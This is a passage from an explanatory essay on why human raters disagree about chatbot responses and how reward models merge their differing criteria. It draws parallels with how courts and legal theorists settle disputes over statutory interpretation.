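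Evidence that written criteria raise agreement is stronger for labelling than for comparing chatbot responses. Röttger's detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about hate speech, while rewording the question in the driving game only weakly affected people's preferences. Designing criteria for high agreement can also distort the labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers classified violence on television with a scheme designed for high agreement. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them together.

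### Preferences made up on the spot

So far, the explanations have assumed that raters have preferences before anybody asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often false. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or built an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. The paper divides raters' responses into four types:

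- **Non-attitudes**: the rater has no preference but answers anyway.
- **Constructed preferences**: the rater forms a preference on the spot, and might form a different one next time.
- **Measurement artifacts**: the answer comes from a problem with the measurement, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
- **Genuine preferences**: the answer reflects a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled.

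The first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

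The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is in PRISM, because the sample contained only people who had contradicted themselves. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a real preference about the exchange. Two identical exchanges could also follow different conversations, so someone who thanked a chatbot for its advice may have been scoring the advice rather than the reply "You're welcome".

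The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. That person may have misunderstood the technical language, but either way, a single rating would have been a poor guide to their standard.

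Less consistent raters rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that unstable answers distort the results. But inconsistent raters may also have a stable, more lenient standard, in which case removing them would discard one side of a disagreement about the task along with the noise.

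In Wu's experiment, people missed that responses had been swapped and defended ones they had rejected. This supports the idea that preferences are constructed, but it doesn't show that they are unstable, because a person who misses a swap might still choose the original response if asked again. Wu cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces, though, in which the swap changed people's later choices.

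*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this more directly. People compared two responses to questions from their own chatbot history, one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time, with 73.9 percent agreement when they had originally called it "much" better and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly" better. The questions were their own, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted.

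Instability on that scale could cause a lot of disagreement. Suppose four raters share one standard but apply it inconsistently, each picking the better response 80 percent of the time. Each would repeat their own choice on 68 percent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the study. All four would make the same choice on 41 percent of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), so they would split on 59 percent without disagreeing about the task, compared with the 39 percent that diverged in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref allowed ties and Zhang left out splits where every preference was slight. Ten people are also too few to give a reliable rate. But Zhang's figures alone can't rule out instability as the main cause.

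### Separating unstable choices from different criteria

To separate the two, researchers need to know how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. Suppose that whenever they see a particular pair, one rater picks response A with probability p and another picks it with probability q. If each choice is independent of the last:

first rater agrees with themselves: p² + (1 − p)²

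second rater agrees with themselves: q² + (1 − q)²

they agree with each other: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The gap between the average of the first two lines and the third is (p − q)². If both raters are equally unsteady, with p = q = 0.8, all three figures are 0.68 and the gap is zero. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, they agree with themselves 75 percent of the time on average but with each other only 26 percent, a gap of 0.49. Instability makes raters agree with themselves less often, but only a difference between the raters creates a gap. Because p − q is squared, differences in opposite directions on different pairs don't cancel out.

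When raters judge the same items twice, those who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent, which widens the gap between their agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. The gap also can't show whether two raters differ in their criteria or in what they know.

Some evidence suggests that raters differ in stable ways. Movva and colleagues estimated separate weights for individual raters from a few of their choices, and these weights improved predictions of the same raters' other choices. That wouldn't happen if raters made up every preference on the spot. The result doesn't show how much of the disagreement these stable differences explain, and the raters had been told to follow their own opinions, which may have encouraged them to differ.

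Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters understand the task, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could give the same answers every time, and pass every check, while judging different things. Detecting these differences requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understand the word.

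Changing the context can also help show why raters disagree. Suppose two raters consistently disagree about the long and short answers on necklaces, and a researcher adds that the user is standing in a shop that closes in two minutes. If both raters now choose the short answer, they had probably been imagining different users. If one still prefers the long answer, that rater probably gives more weight to thoroughness, and perhaps no further detail about the user would change that.

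## What does a reward model learn when its raters use different criteria?

A reward model trained in the usual way learns a single ranking that mixes its raters' criteria. That ranking can put one response first even though most raters prefer another. This is an unintended result of the training formula and the set of responses that raters compare. Newer methods keep more of the disagreement, but each makes an assumption about why raters differ.

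### One scale for everybody

The formula given earlier for predicting raters' choices from reward scores is called the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who described it in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If 60 percent of raters choose A over B and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

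The model assumes that each response has a single quality score that all raters share. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual statistical treatment, in which all the randomness is in the rater's choice and none is in the reward. Two different populations of raters could therefore give the model the same data, and so the same reward gap of 0.41 between responses A and B. In one, every rater leans slightly towards A and would choose it six times out of ten. In the other, 60 percent of raters always choose A and 40 percent always choose B.

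### How a compromise can beat the majority's choice

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, including who the rater is and what standard they applied. The paper points out that raters who interpret the instructions differently may be labelling for different objectives without anyone recording it.

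When a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on pooled choices from raters who use different criteria, it provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a medical question. Answer A is complete but hard to follow, B is fairly complete and very clear, and C is clear but leaves out a lot. Sixty percent of raters judge by completeness and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent judge by clarity and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each alternative:

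| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

If raters compare all the pairs equally often, B gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. B leads because everybody prefers it to C, while only 60 percent prefer A to C.

No three scores can reproduce all these shares. With A fixed at 0, the best fit gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

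Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the total wins the model predicts for each response must equal that response's actual wins. If the prediction for B were too low, raising B's score would improve the fit. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

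The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this makes a model give the lower score to the response that every rater prefers.

B isn't necessarily a bad choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 percent rank A last. Borda count tends to favour responses that few people strongly dislike, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. The trouble is that other routine decisions would have made A the winner:

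- **Taking a majority vote first.** Many developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before training. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it would come first.
- **Leaving out C.** With only two answers to compare, A beats B.
- **Including near-copies.** Suppose the pool contains four almost identical versions of A, and raters split evenly between them. Each version then has a total of 2.7, while B has 2.6.

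The last case is realistic because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar.

Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every response, as raters' slips roughly do. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in this case the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit to raters. Different criteria instead raise the ratings of some responses and lower those of others, as clarity raises B and lowers A. A gap in knowledge can have the same effect, for example if 40 percent of raters don't notice a mistake that only one response contains.

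Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The information is extremely valuable to a minority. Responses that include it could benefit users more on average and still lose most comparisons.

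More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average benefit without information about the raters. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per rater, a developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons from each rater can be enough under some conditions.

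### Training on two tasks at once

The HH-RLHF dataset allows a direct test because its raters worked under two known instructions. Half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

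| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The combined model preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. A response that explains how to do something dangerous is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, and the training data didn't indicate which standard each label was based on.

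The last column comes from a second set of models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Here r² is the share of the variation in scores that the responses account for, and the rest is due to hidden context. This share fell sharply when the researchers combined the two sets of labels. A developer who saw only the 0.53 would know that something was missing from the data, but careless raters could also lower r².

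### Contested pairs

Ordinary preference data don't record which standard a rater used. Zhang and colleagues, who traced most disagreements to causes such as style and vague requests, tested whether reward models at least favour one response less strongly when raters are divided. The difference was small. On HelpSteer2, they trained one model on combined labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 when raters had significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. Bradley–Terry models also failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's label.

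Judge models had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one picked a winner about as often when raters diverged (73.8 percent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 percent). Picking a winner when raters diverge can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. The researchers found six vague requests in the WildBench benchmark where one chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and the judge model marked that response as the loser in five of them.

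Zhang and colleagues then tried to detect contested pairs automatically. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For the Bradley–Terry models, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement.

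| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here means how often the model favoured the response that a rater chose. The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing at finding contested pairs. The best model that predicts a distribution improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, but at an AUROC of 0.615 it still ranks an uncontested pair above a contested one almost four times in ten.

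### What a wide distribution can mean

A mean-and-spread model gives each response an average reward μ and a standard deviation s, which is larger when raters are likely to disagree about the response. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues,

P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are one point apart and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 percent of raters will prefer the better response. If both spreads are 2, the prediction falls to 64 percent.

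A normal curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when raters split into two camps. If half of them score a response 1 and half score it 5, the curve will be highest at 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human scores often form clusters or opposite camps. Its reward model can produce several peaks, and does so more often for responses that divide people more strongly.

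Even a reward model that perfectly predicted how raters split would not show why they disagreed. Suppose a user asks for "something short about Paris for my wedding", the chatbot writes a rhyming poem, and half the raters give it a score of 1. They may have noticed a wrong date, they may dislike rhyme, or they may think the user wanted a speech. The distribution of scores is the same in each case. The developer should correct the other raters' labels in the first case and could cater for different tastes in the second. In the third, the chatbot should probably have asked what the user wanted.

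*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes a narrower distinction, between a pool of annotators that is truly split and a pool whose opinion the model can't predict. More labels help the model predict the pool's opinion, but they don't reduce a true split. The method describes only the pool's overall split, so it doesn't show whether an even split comes from two firm camps or from annotators who are each guessing.

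The cause of the spread matters when a developer uses it to choose responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each predicted range, which penalises responses that might be very bad. With this ranking, one type of model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4 percent of jailbreaks, down from 32.1 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. The method worked because much of the spread came from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. It would also mark down a poem that half the raters loved and half hated.

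### Correcting for generous and strict raters

Some disagreement in scores comes from how people use the scale. One rater gives 80 to a good answer and another gives 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by converting the reward model's score separately for each rater:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset is higher for a generous rater, and the slope is larger for a rater who uses more of the scale. When a person has given few ratings, the method pulls both numbers towards the average. Raj tested it on 1,394 people from PRISM, the dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody and 23.3 with Raj's method, a reduction of 8.58 percent. Most of the gain came from the offsets. The method needed about five ratings per person to beat the common conversion, and with about three it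 did worse.

This correction assumes that raters rank the responses in the same order. As long as the slope is positive, a higher reward always becomes a higher predicted score, so the correction can't change which response a person is predicted to prefer. In Raj's test, accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent with or without it. It can't help with the raters who judge the medical answers by clarity, because they rank the answers in a different order.

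It may also remove a difference that matters. If 70 is the pass mark, a rater who gives a response 60 may disagree about the threshold, having a stricter idea of what is good enough. Another rater may give it 60 and still think it should pass. Their scores are the same, so a developer would have to ask each rater what a pass requires.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead allows for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. The method trains a chat model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It multiplies the gap between two responses by a strength that varies from one comparison to the next. On PRISM, this improved the average fit to the preferences of different demographic groups. But because the strength is always positive, it can weaken or strengthen a preference and cannot reverse it.

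### Personal weights

To represent raters who want different rankings, a model can give each person their own weights over a shared set of features:

r(person u, response) = w₁(u)f₁ + w₂(u)f₂ + … + wₖ(u)fₖ

Here the features f₁ to fₖ describe the response and are the same for everybody, while the weights are specific to person u. If completeness and clarity are both features, the two groups of raters can weight them differently and so rank responses differently. This is close to the weighted sum used earlier for the two moderators, Ruth and Omar, except that the model usually has to learn the features as well as the weights.

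In recent tests on real raters, personal weights did not reliably improve predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal departure from it. On the Community Alignment dataset, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, the method predicted about 67 percent of new choices, 3 percentage points better than the general reward model it started from. Removing every personal departure changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the shared average. Personal weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM either, although PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person.

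The method can find personal differences when they are strong and take the expected form. For simulated raters with very different preferences, a rater's own weights were about 40 points more accurate than another rater's. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They caution that real preferences may be weaker or may not show up in the model's features. Movva and colleagues did get better predictions from personal weights, but they extracted features differently, which may explain some of the difference in results.

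Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error had inflated the accuracy of an older method, Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), which had seemed much more successful. Its published code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After the researchers corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent.

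Tests with simulated people can also make the problem too easy. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), each test user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so a shared list of features exists by design. Even then, two of the tested methods became less accurate after adapting to a user.

### Learning a person's weights from a few choices

A chatbot can't ask every new user for hundreds of comparisons, so several methods try to estimate a person's weights from a handful. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a starting set of weights that needs only one or a few adjustments for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network to estimate the weights in a single step from a few of the person's choices.

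In Eldagla's experiment, this kind of adaptation never beat giving a new person the population's average weights. The researchers tried it on 60 people whose choices the model had not seen. With five comparisons from each person, it was 1.2 points less accurate than the average weights, because the model was fitting noise. With more comparisons, the difference disappeared.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a simplified language model that reads a person's past choices and predicts the next one. They proved that for some people its predictions remain wrong however many choices it sees, because a choice shows which response the person preferred but not by how much. Adding the time each choice took can solve this in theory, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. With long responses, though, a slow choice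 may only mean there was a lot to read.

All these methods assume that a person's standard stays much the same from one choice to the next. They also need examples that reveal how much weight the person gives each relevant criterion. Five comparisons between equally clear answers would not show how much a person values clarity.

### Who decides what the features are?

Personal weights help only if the features include the criteria that raters use. When a model learns its own features, people may struggle to tell what those features represent. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret what their model had learned by comparing it with patterns for named concepts, such as confidence and formatting. To find those patterns, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept. When a second language model wrote the pairs from the same prompts, the resulting pattern for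 "repetition" didn't match the first. Their similarity was −0.25, on a scale from −1 (exact opposites) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

A developer can instead write the list of features by hand, but any criterion left off the list will distort the weights. Suppose the list for the forum's ban on slurs has two features: whether a comment contains a slur and whether it aims the slur at somebody. Ruth keeps comments that quote a slur to condemn it, so the model learns that she tolerates slurs aimed at nobody. It then predicts that she would keep a joke that uses a slur without aiming it at anyone. She would remove the joke, because it doesn't quote the slur to condemn it. The joke has the same features as the comments she keeps, so no weights can give it a different verdict. More examples of Ruth's decisions wouldn't help until somebody added quotation to the list.

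## How do courts handle disputes about what counts?

Courts settle disputes about what counts by giving somebody the authority to choose a reading, which later courts follow. Judges who lose the vote may still think the others have misread the law. A few American states have also tried to make all their judges interpret statutes by one method. In Oregon, this gave judges a shared list of evidence to consider, but they could still read the same words differently.

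### Two ways to disagree about the law

Ronald Dworkin's *Law's Empire* (1986) distinguishes two ways lawyers can disagree about whether a legal claim is true. One of his examples is the claim that nobody in California may drive faster than 55 miles an hour. Most lawyers would say that this is true if the state legislature voted for it. Two lawyers who agree on that test might still disagree about whether the vote took place. Dworkin calls this an empirical disagreement, and the official records can settle it. Two other lawyers might agree about everything that happened in the legislature but disagree about what makes a legal claim true. Dworkin calls this a theoretical disagreement, and when it occurs between judges, it is a task disagreement.

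Dworkin's best-known real case is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers. Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, summarises Dworkin's account of the two opinions. The dissent read the statute's words as someone would who knew nothing special about their context or authors, so Elmer could inherit. The majority held that a statute has no consequence the legislators would have rejected if they had thought of it, so he could not. The judges already agreed about the poisoning and the will, so more evidence about either would not have settled their disagreement.

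The literal approach lost in *Riggs* but won in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), a US Supreme Court case. A public agency had spent $78 million on a dam that threatened the habitat of a small fish, the snail darter. The majority applied the Endangered Species Act as written and stopped the dam, holding that a court may not ignore clear text because the result seems silly. Dissenting justices wanted an interpretation that made some practical sense.

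Some hard legal disputes are not theoretical. Leiter points out that judges may agree that the legislature's intention decides a case and still disagree about what the intention was. They disagree about the answer because they share a test but have too little evidence to apply it. This is true even if the missing evidence can never be found.

### Is there a right answer?

Dworkin believed that disputes like the one in *Riggs* have a right answer, which judges find by looking for the best interpretation of their legal system as a whole. The answer may exist even if nobody can prove it to the other side.

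He used such cases to attack legal positivism, the theory that law rests on social facts. In H.L.A. Hart's version, the tests for valid law in a society are the ones its officials use and feel obliged to use. This seems to mean that judges can disagree about the tests only by disagreeing about how many officials use each one. But the judges in *Riggs* were arguing about which test was correct.

Leiter, who defends positivism, accepts that positivists can't take these arguments at face value. He offers two other explanations. Judges may sincerely but wrongly believe that the law already contains an answer, although officials have never settled on a test that would provide one. Or they may realise, perhaps only half-consciously, that there is no answer, and present their view of what the law should be as a view of what it is. Leiter answers his critics in *Theoretical Disagreements in Law*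 (2016) and stands by the first explanation.

He also argues that theoretical disagreements are rare. Lawyers turn away most people with hopeless claims, most lawsuits settle, and few losers appeal. In 2007, US federal district courts closed 254,850 cases, and parties filed only 60,668 appeals in the federal courts of appeals. Positivism explains this well, because lawyers who know which tests officials use can usually predict the result.

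But judges who agree about most cases could still be using different tests. A judge who follows the plain meaning of statutes and a judge who follows the legislators' intentions will decide most cases the same way, just as Ruth and Omar agree about every slur aimed at somebody. Leiter replies that there is no evidence for this objection, since American judges tend to be opportunistic and don't apply one theory in every case. That casts doubt on the idea that each judge has a stable hidden theory, but it doesn't show that judges share one.

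Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner, two federal appeals judges with sharply opposed theories of interpretation, disagreed in only 2 percent of cases, according to a study cited by Landau (2011) in *Oregon as a Laboratory of Statutory Interpretation*. Their theories may usually lead to the same result, or may have little influence on how the judges decide.

Watson proposes a third view in *How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement*, which is that positivism doesn't require officials to agree on anything as precise as "follow the ordinary meaning" or "follow the legislators' intentions". They can agree on more general grounds, such as that courts must give effect to what the legislature enacted, and still disagree about the details. Watson also thinks that philosophers take judges' language too literally. Given the setting judges write in, a judge who writes as if the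 law has one definite answer need not be confused or dishonest.

| View | What divided the judges in *Riggs* | Was there a right answer before they ruled? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Which test makes a claim about the law true | Yes, even if nobody could prove it |
| Leiter | A question that existing law left open, whether or not they realised it | No, unless officials already shared a test that settled it |
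| Watson | The details of general grounds that they shared | Only if the general grounds were enough to settle it |

The same three views could apply to Ruth and Omar's dispute over quoted slurs. If Dworkin's view extends to forum rules, one of them may be wrong about the ban despite knowing all the facts. On Leiter's view, neither is right until the moderators develop a common practice or somebody with authority decides. On Watson's view, the moderators' shared ideas about the ban might rule out some readings, such as one that protects only the forum's owner, but still leave open whether it covers quotations.

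### Text and purpose

American judges have two main theories of how to read statutes. Purposivists favour the interpretation that best serves the statute's purpose, while textualists favour what the enacted words mean, usually to an ordinary reader. Both aim to respect the legislature's authority to make law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

Legal philosophers have long tested such theories on an imaginary rule, "no vehicles in the park". Suppose a town adopted it to protect people on foot:

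| Object | Textualist | Purposivist |
|---|---|---|
| Family car | Banned | Banned |
| Bicycle | Banned, since most people call it a vehicle | Depends on how dangerous bicycles are to walkers |
| Ambulance on a call | Banned, unless the judge allows an exception for absurd results | Allowed, since it is there to help people |
| Broken-down army truck on display as a war memorial | Unclear, since it looks like a vehicle but carries nothing | Allowed, since it can't run anyone over |

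The two judges may agree about everything the ambulance is doing, but they give different weights to the word "vehicle" and to the safety of walkers. Purposivists can also disagree about the rule's purpose. If the town wanted clean air, a petrol car would still be a problem but an electric one might not be.

Courts often find evidence of a statute's purpose in its legislative history, such as committee reports and debates. Katzmann (2012), a federal appeals judge, argued that courts should respect these materials because Congress, as government agencies know, regards them as essential to understanding its statutes. Textualists object that legislators vote on the text, not the reports.

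### Does a word have one ordinary meaning?

Textualism would end more disputes if judges could look up a word's ordinary meaning. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) tested two popular ways of doing this: reading a dictionary and searching a corpus, a large collection of texts that shows how people use a word.

In the main experiment, 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 other people decided whether 25 things, from a bus to a zip line, were vehicles. Tobia randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group relied on their own understanding of "vehicle". The second received a dictionary definition, beginning "a means of carrying or transporting something". The third received words that often appear near "vehicle" in news articles, with some example sentences. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the made-up word "ailac" so that people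 would use the material provided instead of their own knowledge.

Every judge who relied on their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, but only 68 percent of judges given the corpus material did. Of the judges given the dictionary definition, 32.3 percent called crutches a vehicle, compared with 8.3 percent of those who relied on their own understanding. Nearly all the judges given the dictionary definition classed canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, while nearly all those given the corpus material excluded them.

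A smaller experiment helps explain the gap. Eighty-two people rated how far each of ten things was a "prototypical" vehicle and how far it was "technically" one. Answers based on the corpus correlated closely with the prototypical ratings (0.93), and answers based on the dictionary with the technical ratings (0.95). The corpus mostly helps people recognise typical vehicles, while the dictionary helps them see what might count in a broader sense. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" could call for the broad sense, and a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" for the narrow one. When the wording gives no such clue, judges can't use either tool to decide which sense applies.

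Asking people what they understood by "vehicle" didn't always give an answer either. About half of each group, including the judges, counted a canoe as a vehicle. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this split, since only about 5 percent of people denied that a car or a bus was a vehicle.

Tobia also estimated how often a person would get the ordinary meaning wrong by relying on one tool alone. This meant choosing how many people have to call something a vehicle before it counts as one. The results for judges were:

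| Share who must call it a vehicle | Errors with the corpus | Errors with the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| 75% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 50.8% |

The tools seem equally reliable at the lowest cutoff, but at the highest, the dictionary is wrong half the time because it includes many things that only some people call vehicles. Surveys can measure how many people agree, but a court still has to decide how many are enough. In a further experiment with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon" and "food", both tools again differed from how people themselves understood the words.

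These error rates don't show how often judges go wrong in real cases, where they know the context and can compare several kinds of evidence. Participants also classified objects rather than deciding whether anyone had broken a rule, and Balagopalan's experiments with dress codes and pet rules found that the two tasks can produce different verdicts. Newer surveys, described in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022), come closer to real disputes because researchers ask ordinary people the statutory questions themselves and compare the answers with textualist judges' opinions.

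Textualist judges disagree with each other too. *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, Egbert and Lee, 2023) discusses *Pulsifer v. United States*, a case about a sentencing law that denies leniency to some defendants with criminal records. The law listed three kinds of record joined by "and", so it was unclear whether a defendant needed all three to lose the chance of leniency or only one. Tobia, Egbert and Lee recommend that judges sometimes combine traditional tools such as dictionaries with corpus searches and surveys. That should give more reliable results when the methods agree, but they would not agree on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

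### What judges say about their own methods

Few judges seem to follow either theory strictly. Abbe Gluck, a law professor, and Richard Posner, who retired as a judge in 2017, interviewed 42 federal appellate judges for a study published in 2018. *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes their findings. All 42 used legislative history, and none accepted the label "textualist" without qualification. Very few said they began with the text of the statute. Yet none thought purpose was more important than text, and even those who emphasised purpose would not go beyond what the words allowed.

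So most of these judges used much the same criteria but seem to have weighed them differently. The largest differences were linked to a judge's age, experience working in Congress, and service on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Younger judges followed rules of interpretation more closely, while older judges spoke more openly about their own role in filling gaps in statutes.

The judges may not be typical of appellate judges. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that some may have adjusted their answers for Posner, who had well-known views on the subject and had sometimes been unkind to those who disagreed. The judges were also describing their own reasoning, which people do with varying accuracy.

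### How courts settle a reading without agreement

Judges don't have to agree on a theory of how to interpret laws to decide a case. On most appeals courts, several judges hear each case and the majority decides, even if its members have different reasons. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and its decision becomes a precedent that lower courts must follow. If the legislature dislikes the result, it can change the law. After the snail darter case, Congress passed a law in 1979 that allowed the dam to go ahead, but it didn't settle whether judges should apply a clear statute when the result seems silly.

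Precedent can also preserve mistakes. Oregon's supreme court has sometimes held that once it has interpreted a statute, only the legislature can change that interpretation. Landau, a justice on that court, thinks the rule arose from a misunderstanding of older cases about statutes that Oregon had copied from other states.

Judges also use canons, which are general rules for reading legal texts. Some researchers have proposed using them for AI rules too. One canon, the rule of lenity, favours the defendant when a criminal statute is unclear. Another assumes that every word in a statute adds meaning. Landau points out that lawyers have deliberately repeated themselves since at least the fourteenth century, when they used French, English and Latin words for the same thing so that everyone would understand. A judge who applies this canon may therefore find a distinction that nobody intended.

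Legislatures can't correct problems they don't know about. Katzmann discussed practical ways for courts to tell Congress about problems in the statutes they review, and for Congress to make its meaning clearer.

### Making one method binding

The US Supreme Court treats its interpretation of a statute as a precedent, but generally not its statements about how to interpret statutes. The justices can therefore argue about method again in the next case. Some state courts do treat method as binding, as Gluck (2010) reports in *The States as Laboratories of Statutory Interpretation*. In 1993, Oregon's supreme court unanimously adopted three steps for every statute:

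1. Read the text in its context, using rules about wording.
2. If the meaning is still unclear, look at the legislative history.
3. If it is still unclear, use general maxims, such as the rule of lenity.

Before this, judges had used whatever evidence they liked. In 71 of 105 relevant cases from 1988 to 1992, the court turned to legislative history or general maxims at the outset, even when it thought the text was clear. Three studies show how much that changed:

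| Period | Cases | Used legislative history | Used general maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 137 | 33 | 11 |
| 1999–2006 | 150 | 9 | 0 |
| 2006–May 2009 | 35 | 6 | 1 |

Judges accepted the three-step method even when they disliked it. Gluck found 20 dissenting opinions that discussed the steps, and every dissenter agreed that the steps applied. One appeals judge complained that the method had produced "patently silly results" but still followed it.

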